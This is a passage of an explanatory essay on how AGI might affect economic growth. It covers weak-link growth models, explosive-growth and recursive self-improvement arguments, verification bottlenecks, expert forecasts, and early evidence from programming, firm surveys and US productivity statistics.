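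Their equation can also show what happens when those people move, although the paper doesn't work out this case. Suppose that cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of GDP. Suppose too that the two groups of workers earn the same wage and that the freed workers are just as good at the other jobs. Then moving them doubles the labour in the remaining human tasks. With σ at 0.3, *r* is −7/3, and

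(Y′/Y)^r = (2^r + 1)/3 = (0.198 + 1)/3 = 0.399.

Raising 0.399 to the power −3/7 gives 1.48, so output rises by 48% instead of 19%. If cognitive workers earn 50% more than other workers, there are fewer of them to move, and output rises by about 43%.

Capital would then be the scarcest input, so its owners would earn unusually high returns and have good reason to build more machines, vehicles and buildings. Growth models often assume that capital keeps pace with output in the long run. If it did here, its term in the equation would become (Y′/Y)^r/3 instead of 1/3, and output would rise by 169%. This figure and the last two columns below are extensions of the paper's equation, not results from the paper.

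| σ | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move | They move and capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 300% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% | 1,500% |

The gains in the last column are optimistic. Many accountants would make poor electricians, at least at first, it takes years to build enough workshops and equipment for millions of new manual workers, and the amount of land is fixed. But none of these gains requires smarter AI, new inventions or robots. They come from the kind of adjustments economies made when farm machinery freed workers for factories. So 18% is a bad estimate of how much richer AGI would make us over several decades, even if σ is 0.3.

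### Intelligence saturation and wages

Kording and Marinescu, a neuroscientist and an economist, make a similar argument but divide the economy differently, into a sector that produces physical output and a sector that produces intelligence. The two combine to make everything people buy. A job counts as physical work if somebody needs to be there to do it, so the physical sector includes surgery, arguing a case live in court and teaching in a classroom, even though they all take a lot of thought.

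Each sector has its own kind of capital, and workers can move freely between them. AI can replace people fairly easily in the intelligence sector, while machines replace people much less easily in the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu borrow their elasticity between the two sectors from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing, which makes physical output and intelligence complements. As AI grows, the value of additional intelligence falls towards zero because physical output limits what it can add, an effect they call intelligence saturation. A car factory with smarter controllers wastes less metal and makes more cars, but only up to the mechanical limits of its machines. Cooking needs both a cook and a recipe, and Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that would dramatically improve how much we enjoy food.

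In this model, automation pushes wages up by raising total output and pushes them down by crowding workers into physical jobs. In the baseline simulation, the output effect is stronger at first but the crowding effect later becomes stronger, so wages rise and then fall. A government that saw wages rising in the early years of automation could easily conclude, wrongly, that they would keep rising.

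Crowding can sharply lower pay in the three-part economy above. With σ at 0.3, if the freed workers move before capital grows, output is 48% higher but the wage is 63% lower, because twice as many people are competing to use the same machines. In practice, firms would probably give some of the machines' tasks back to people, so the wage would fall less. Once capital had caught up, the wage would be about 2.7 times its original level. This supports Kording and Marinescu's recommendation to invest in physical capital while automation is under way. They also suggest slowing automation, which would give up some growth, and taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services.

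Kording and Marinescu's results change a lot with their assumptions. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and then level off. If it doubles every two years and intelligence can substitute for physical output, wages rise, fall, and then grow without limit after AI has taken over all the intelligence work. They chose several of the model's numbers for illustration, so the simulations describe possibilities and aren't forecasts. In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs shrinks, which statisticians could watch for.

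### Where extra genius has value

Models like these treat thinking as a single input, but some questions need much more of it than others. *Genius on Demand* (2025), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, distinguishes routine knowledge workers, who apply what is already known, from geniuses, who create new knowledge at a cost that rises with the distance from what is known. When geniuses are scarce, they should mostly work on questions at the edge of a field and leave the gaps between known answers to routine workers.

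Suppose doctors know how patients respond to 10 and 20 milligrams of a drug. An ordinary pharmacologist can make a good guess about 15, so a genius adds little there. The response to 200 milligrams is much harder to guess. If AI supplies genius cheaply, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect human geniuses to move at first to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI that is nearly as efficient as a human genius could replace routine knowledge workers completely.

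On this view, cheap genius-level AI would add most in fields with many important questions whose answers are far from anything people already know, such as the biology of ageing. Even there, somebody would still have to test drugs on animals or patients. The AI would add little to most office work, where people can usually work out the answer from what they already know.

GDP would also not capture part of the benefit. According to Conversable Economist, progress against cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might matter more for well-being than AI's effect on economic growth. A cheap cure that gave people ten more healthy years could add little to GDP, but most people would prefer it to a pay rise.

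### How much of past growth came from automation?

The gains so far are one-off increases. Growth would stay higher only if AI kept improving the economy year after year, and early estimates of that effect were small. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expected in a May 2024 working paper that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade, or about 1% in total. A month later, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Both estimates date from the first half of 2024 and cover only ten years, so we can't learn much about AGI from them.

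Jones and Tonetti use the past as a better guide. They measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that growth in capital and labour cannot explain. Replacing a worker with a machine does not raise TFP at first, because firms switch gradually, at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve quickly while people hardly improve at all. For example, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

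To measure this, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a chatbot tool, to list 100 or more tasks that an industry has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. For American private business, the share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year.

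The productivity of labour, in the adjusted form the model uses, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation leaves the same workers with fewer tasks, which by itself would have raised that productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. People's improvement at their tasks, together with every other source of growth outside machines, therefore contributed about −0.1% a year. TFP as a whole grew by 1.2% a year, so improvements in machines had to make up the difference. Since capital's share of income averaged 35%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is the paper's main historical finding.

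If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then. In a talk about a month before this draft, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the same researchers estimated that automation accounted for around half of past growth.

This result depends heavily on the chatbot's answers. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and test what happens if the true rate of automation was half the chatbot's estimate. The lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business, from 9.5 to 2.0 in the computer industry, and to below zero in software. The true gaps could be larger, but the evidence that machines improve much faster than people would nearly disappear outside a few industries.

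The plan is to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency. This would reveal random errors but not a bias the chatbot repeats every time, such as a tendency to list tasks with a well-documented history of mechanisation and overlook the ones nobody wrote about.

### Growth if automation continues

Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their simulations of the future. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. Output then grows faster and funds more research, though weak links slow the loop down.

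If AI continues the historical pattern in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually take over every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

In the other simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, which is in the range that Fukuyama doubts any rich economy will reach. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer usable at that point. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual rate, so its dates are better read as years after the start of a similar jump in growth.

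Jones's slides from May 2026 revise growth in the fast case up to 13%, from about 10%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post from July, reports that growth reaches that rate in 2040 and that the newer version sets σ at 0.2. With that value, the formula for infinite cognitive labour would give a gain of only 11%. The revised research therefore suggests a smaller immediate gain from AGI but, in the fast case, faster growth later.

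Whether growth explodes depends on a number the paper calls Φ, which measures how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of

Φn/(1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth. In the fast case Φ is about 2. In the slow case it is 0.95, and with population growth of 1% a year the economy would eventually grow at 19% a year, though it would take a very long time to get there. So even the "slow" case ends in growth far beyond anything in history, unless some tasks always need people.

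That long-run figure is fragile because Φ is so close to 1. The March version includes no simulation with the halved rate of automation, but it does give a rough formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate)/3%.

An automation rate of 1.7% makes Φ about 1. Halving that rate, with everything else unchanged, makes Φ about 0.57 and long-run growth about 1.3% a year, which is lower than today's. A full recalculation would change other parts of the model too, so 1.3% isn't a serious forecast. But the gap between 1.3% and 19% shows how little we can learn from the model about the far future while its main input is a chatbot's estimate.

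History partly supports the slow case. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest of them. But none of the earlier inventions could do most of the thinking involved in inventing the next one, so they are an imperfect guide to AGI.

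Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he warns that the harms could arrive sooner than the benefits. In the model, growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at nearly all economically important tasks by about 2030, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

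## Could AI remove the remaining economic bottlenecks itself?

In Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast, growth is limited because people keep doing some essential tasks for decades and the supply of people hardly grows. AI and robots that could do every task would remove that limit, but this assumes more than AGI, which covers only cognitive work. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments that growth would then become explosive, meaning that world output in some year would be more than 30% above that of any earlier year. They think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century.

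### Labour that can be built

An economy can turn some of its output into more machines and buildings, but not into more workers. When a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output less than doubles, and each further doubling adds less. Machine workers would remove this limit, because factories could build more of them and they could build more factories.

Suppose that machines do all the work. Each machine costs *c* and produces *y* a year, owners spend a share *s* of output on new machines, and a fraction *d* of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines, and therefore output, grows each year by

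*g* = *sy*/*c* − *d*.

If a machine costs $100,000, produces $50,000 a year and lasts about ten years, and owners reinvest 40% of output, the stock of machines grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. If the machine cost only $40,000, the stock would grow by 40% a year and double about every two years. Neither case requires new inventions.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a fuller version, in which machine workers take over labour's 70% share of production and ordinary capital keeps the other 30%. Rearranging their condition for explosive growth gives

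*g* ≈ 30% × *s* × (150,000/*c*)^0.7,

where *c* is the cost of one machine worker in dollars. They take an estimate that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and work out that this much computing costs about $15,000 per worker. With 20% of output saved, which is normal by the historical standards of Western countries, growth just reaches 30%.

The result depends heavily on that $15,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures seem to imply a higher cost. At the 40% utilisation they assume, one Nvidia H100 chip could run 1.6 workers. The chip costs $60,000 including three years of electricity, which is $37,500 per worker. They also leave out robot bodies, though they mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. The table puts these costs into the formula.

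| Cost of one machine worker | Basis | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 30% |
| $37,500 | their chip figures, with electricity | 16% |
| $115,000 | their estimate plus a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| $150,000 | a brain that does ten times as many calculations | 6% |

Many jobs don't need a robot, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years. AI might also need less computing than a brain. Even so, machines that can do everything might not cause explosive growth if they were expensive. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* estimates much faster growth. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and finds that an economy of self-replicating machines could double roughly every year. But it assumes that labour is free, which is the assumption most in doubt.

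### Research that improves the machines

Copying the same machines gives fast growth, but growth keeps accelerating only if the machines also improve. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Suppose doubling all the machines would, by itself, double output. An economy with twice the machines can also do twice the research, so it ends up producing about 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as much. Because output more than doubles whenever the machines double, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

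If shortages of land or energy meant that doubling the machines alone raised output by only 60%, output would still double (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), which is the break-even point. Erdil and Besiroglu think the real figure is well above 60%. This loop doesn't run today because the researchers are people, and a richer economy doesn't have proportionally more of them.

Automating research alone may not be enough to remove the remaining bottlenecks. In their review of the theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. AI that did ordinary jobs would therefore probably add more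 to output than AI that only did research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in others. For example, better chips help AI software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. In their World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they say that if every sector automated equally, machines would need to take over only 13% of tasks for growth to explode.

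Those thresholds are low. But if tasks are strong complements, AI that does 13% of them and never learns to do more can't cause an explosion, because the other 87% would soon cap output. Davidson and colleagues say their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. They therefore disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how quickly machines can take over the remaining tasks.

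### Is the research loop already strong enough?

The economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues try to measure the loop within AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they put at 1, because both research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have roughly tripled each year;
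- the response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency;
- the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point of capability.

The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent, when the gain from AI was still unclear. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point has added roughly 9% to productivity. This is below 15%, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the loop is getting stronger.

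Their conclusion is sensitive to the first number. They also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But if research effort now grows much faster than threefold, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months, which could have made total effort grow that fast.

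Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research ability as a single quantity. No number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. AI therefore has to learn to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks still left to people will hold up research. It also has to do more work per chip, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread more thinly as it takes on more tasks. Each kind of progress needs a score above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

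Both scores exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower score in 80% of simulations. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold, so better data on it would reduce the model's uncertainty more than better data on any other input.

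Faster AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to come first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. An AI could become very good at making AI programs run faster without becoming much better at managing a building site.

### Energy, machines and time

Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and towns and buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that neither energy nor land is likely to prevent explosive growth. But at 30% growth a year, output rises a hundredfold in 18 years and a thousandfold in 26. Unless each unit of output came to need much less land and energy, growth would require more than all the habitable land within 18 years and about all the sunlight within 26. The practical limits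 would come sooner, because people would not want to cover all the fields and oceans with solar panels.

How fast people and robots can build is a more immediate limit. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, so explosive growth would require roughly twice China's fastest pace. Robots could work on power stations day and night, and AI could design ones that are easier to build. It seems AI could remove this bottleneck, although today's factories would have to make the first robots.

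Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for producing more chips. The chip production loop is the most likely to work, but it is also one of the slower ones because building chip factories takes longer than rewriting software.

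Experiments are harder to speed up by adding machines, because many have to run in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models assume any number of researchers can work in parallel. Adding researchers speeds up real research only as far as people can split the work into useful pieces and combine the results.

This applies to AI research too. Suppose that the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so there would be infinitely many generations within two years. If each generation took at least a month to train and test, there would be only four in the first 22.5 months and then one a month, which would still be extraordinarily fast. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that accelerating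 progress would probably end this way, once developers could no longer shorten the time between generations.

### Checking and liability

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the bottleneck will be people's capacity to check what AI has done and take responsibility for it. A lawyer who takes three hours to draft a contract and one hour to check it can complete two in an eight-hour day. If AI drafts the contracts instantly, the lawyer can complete eight. Smarter AI won't raise that number unless it makes the contracts quicker to check or good enough to sign unread.

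AI could do the checking, but how much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. If two AI systems each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% still get through if the second system misses the same errors as the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so AI checking can produce false confidence. They also expect companies to stop hiring the juniors who would have become the next expert checkers.

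This is much more serious for some tasks than for others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and a company can test a new warehouse layout in a week, but it may take decades to find out whether a bridge design or a pension plan was sound. Liability is easier to supply than expertise. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell guarantees on AI's work, much as insurers cover surgeons, though an insurer can set a sensible price only after seeing how often the work fails.

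Firms can also skip checking AI's work. Catalini and colleagues argue that this will often be profitable, because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. A shortage of checkers would then limit how much useful work AI does but not how much it does overall, so it would be a poor safeguard against harm.

### Permission and customers' preferences

AI can draft a planning application but can't approve it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also ban AI from particular jobs, such as deciding court cases. If tasks are strong complements, banning AI from a few essential ones could slow growth more than a light tax on all AI use.

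Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because AI would bring enormous wealth and military power to any country that allowed it. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control. They also note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports between the 1780s and the 1840s, yet smugglers got both out. The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners, but it doesn't show that governments can't restrain their own citizens. Still, world output could explode if a few large countries went ahead, even if most refused.

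Some customers will want a person even when a machine is better. Chess programs beat every human player, but people still pay to watch human champions. Suppose 5% of tasks will always need a person for this reason, and σ is 0.3. Infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by 3.6 in Jones and Tonetti's formula and by about 72 in Erdil and Besiroglu's version. The second figure is larger because Erdil and Besiroglu move all the workers and capital from the automated tasks into the remaining 5%. Not everyone can become a chess champion or a therapist, so the actual gain would be somewhere in between.

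In Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, 25% of tasks always need people and σ is one-third, but output still rises eightfold. For growth to reach 30% a year, that rise would have to happen within about eight years. Spread evenly over 30 years, it would mean growth of about 7% a year.

Customers can value a job that isn't needed to produce more machines. Robots that can mine ore, make chips and build more robots don't need kindergarten teachers to do it. Measured GDP might grow slowly because people spent much of their income on teachers and carers, while energy use, chip production and military strength grew explosively. Slow GDP growth therefore wouldn't prove that AI's power was growing slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu say they care more about these physical changes than about GDP.

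### Two critics of the weak-link forecasts

Coey (2026) says in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve every task, but Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are greatest. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that grows with investment. It assumes that machines either replace people at a task or leave the task to them, whereas AI might help a nurse care for more patients. Coey also doubts that figures from the past 40 years or more will still apply once AI changes how scientists work.

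A weak-link economist could answer most of this. Firms have always had reason to remove bottlenecks, and the historical rate of automation already includes whatever they achieved. Teaching has long been expensive, yet schools still need teachers. Digital workers add little if they can do only the tasks that machines already do cheaply. But the economist has no good answer to Coey's last point, because old data can't rule out a change in the rate of automation. Coey admits that suggesting improvements to a model is much easier than building them.

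Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks this change has already begun. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when it moved from systems built for one task to systems that apply what they learn from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Jones expects people to keep some jobs for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey forecasts that by about 2030 robots will be able to do whichever of these tasks growth needs. He thinks robot software mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

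McCluskey's argument is weakest when it moves from cognitive tasks to physical ones. He relies on how quickly the tasks AI can complete on a computer are getting longer, but a failed attempt there does almost no harm. A robot that rewires a house has to cope with old walls and hidden pipes, and one mistake can start a fire. He also says that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and he expects energy to become one of them. That goes too far, because scarce energy can limit output just as scarce workers can. He would be right in the longer run if robots could build power stations quickly enough.

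### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030:

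- **Slow:** AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but respondents could assume that laws or habits would delay its use.

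On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. The median forecast in every group, including staff at AI companies, was growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of around 2%. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, which would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than under their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the fall, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

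The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the economists' reasons in a post with the same title as the paper. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Erdil and Besiroglu would reply that no earlier technology made it possible to build workers.

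The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario are hard to reconcile with the growth models. In that scenario, robots can do most physical work as cheaply as people, and firms would have twenty years to adopt them before 2050. Growth of 3.5% implies that barriers to adoption would last for most of that time, or that the tasks still left to people would severely limit growth. The economists weren't confident in their forecast, but even their 80% range for growth in 2050, from 1% to 7%, is far below 30%.

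Karger and colleagues also studied why the experts disagreed. Someone might forecast high growth because they think rapid progress is likely or because they think capable AI would have large effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 30%. Their forecasts are 2.15% and 2.45%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Suppose two others both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other expects 10%. Their forecasts are 2.14% and 3.12%, a difference of almost 1 percentage point.

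Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to measure how much each source of disagreement contributed to the spread in long-run forecasts. Most of the spread came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Experts could therefore agree about how good AI models had become and still disagree about growth.

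## How much has AI added to the economy so far?

People have used chatbots at work for nearly four years, which is long enough to check some of the forecasts against results. So far AI has greatly sped up some tasks, raised the output of finished products much less, and had no clearly identifiable effect on national productivity figures.

### From code to software

Programming is the best place to look, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes accepted into the company's product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April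 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, an increase of 109%. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This reduced the estimated gain to 46%. That may still be too high, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically firm. However, He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

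The developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured whether the extra code was useful. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for other firms. Output rose by about 44% in repositories started since 2022. In older code, which banks and airlines have a lot of, it rose by only 12%, too small a rise to distinguish from chance.

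In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

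| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits led to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the weak-link model. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

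Releases are an imperfect measure, because a team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each version instead of publishing more often. So Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data. People also have limited time for using apps.

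Average gains across all programmers are lower still. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) ran a detector of AI-written code on the work of 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%. People would presumably have written much of this code anyway.

### Firms and their profits

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. But only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39% a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Over the same year, the share of large organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%, though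 it stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

The share of organisations reporting any gain could stay at 37% even if the gains themselves grew. A company whose gain rose from 1% of profits to 4%, for example, would not change it. But the share of "high performers", which McKinsey defines as organisations that attribute at least 5% of their EBIT to AI and call its effect significant, has also stayed flat, at about 6% of respondents. Profit is also a poor measure of what AI adds to the economy. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, competition may push down the price of a contract until the firms earn no more than before, and their clients get the benefit. All these figures are also self-reported, in surveys by a consultancy that sells advice on AI.

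A larger survey by economists, including some at central banks, had similar results. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year.

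Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on who is asked and how. The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Based on that survey, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) reports that 24.6% of American businesses were using AI in early October 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

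At the other extreme, the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's own training programme. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for business training aren't typical, and the 86% includes any shop that uses a chatbot to write an advertisement.

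The Census figures are also hard to compare over time because the survey questions have changed. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the numbers. Willison points out that since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". Some owners may answer this differently from a question about AI, even though the form explains the change.

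### The national figures

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Newspapers gave more attention to the quarterly figure of 3.6%, which is how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. Productivity rose about 0.9% during the quarter itself.

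US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the improvement started about three years before ChatGPT, and growth has slowed since 2024 while AI spread. The BLS now puts growth at 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI.

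Even if the gains in programming are real, we shouldn't expect to see much effect in the productivity statistics yet. Software is only about 2% of GDP, so if its value rose by 30%, matching the rise in releases, GDP would be about 0.6% higher. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the BLS first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then raised the estimate to 2.1% three months later. That revision was more than three times as large as the yearly growth we would expect from software.

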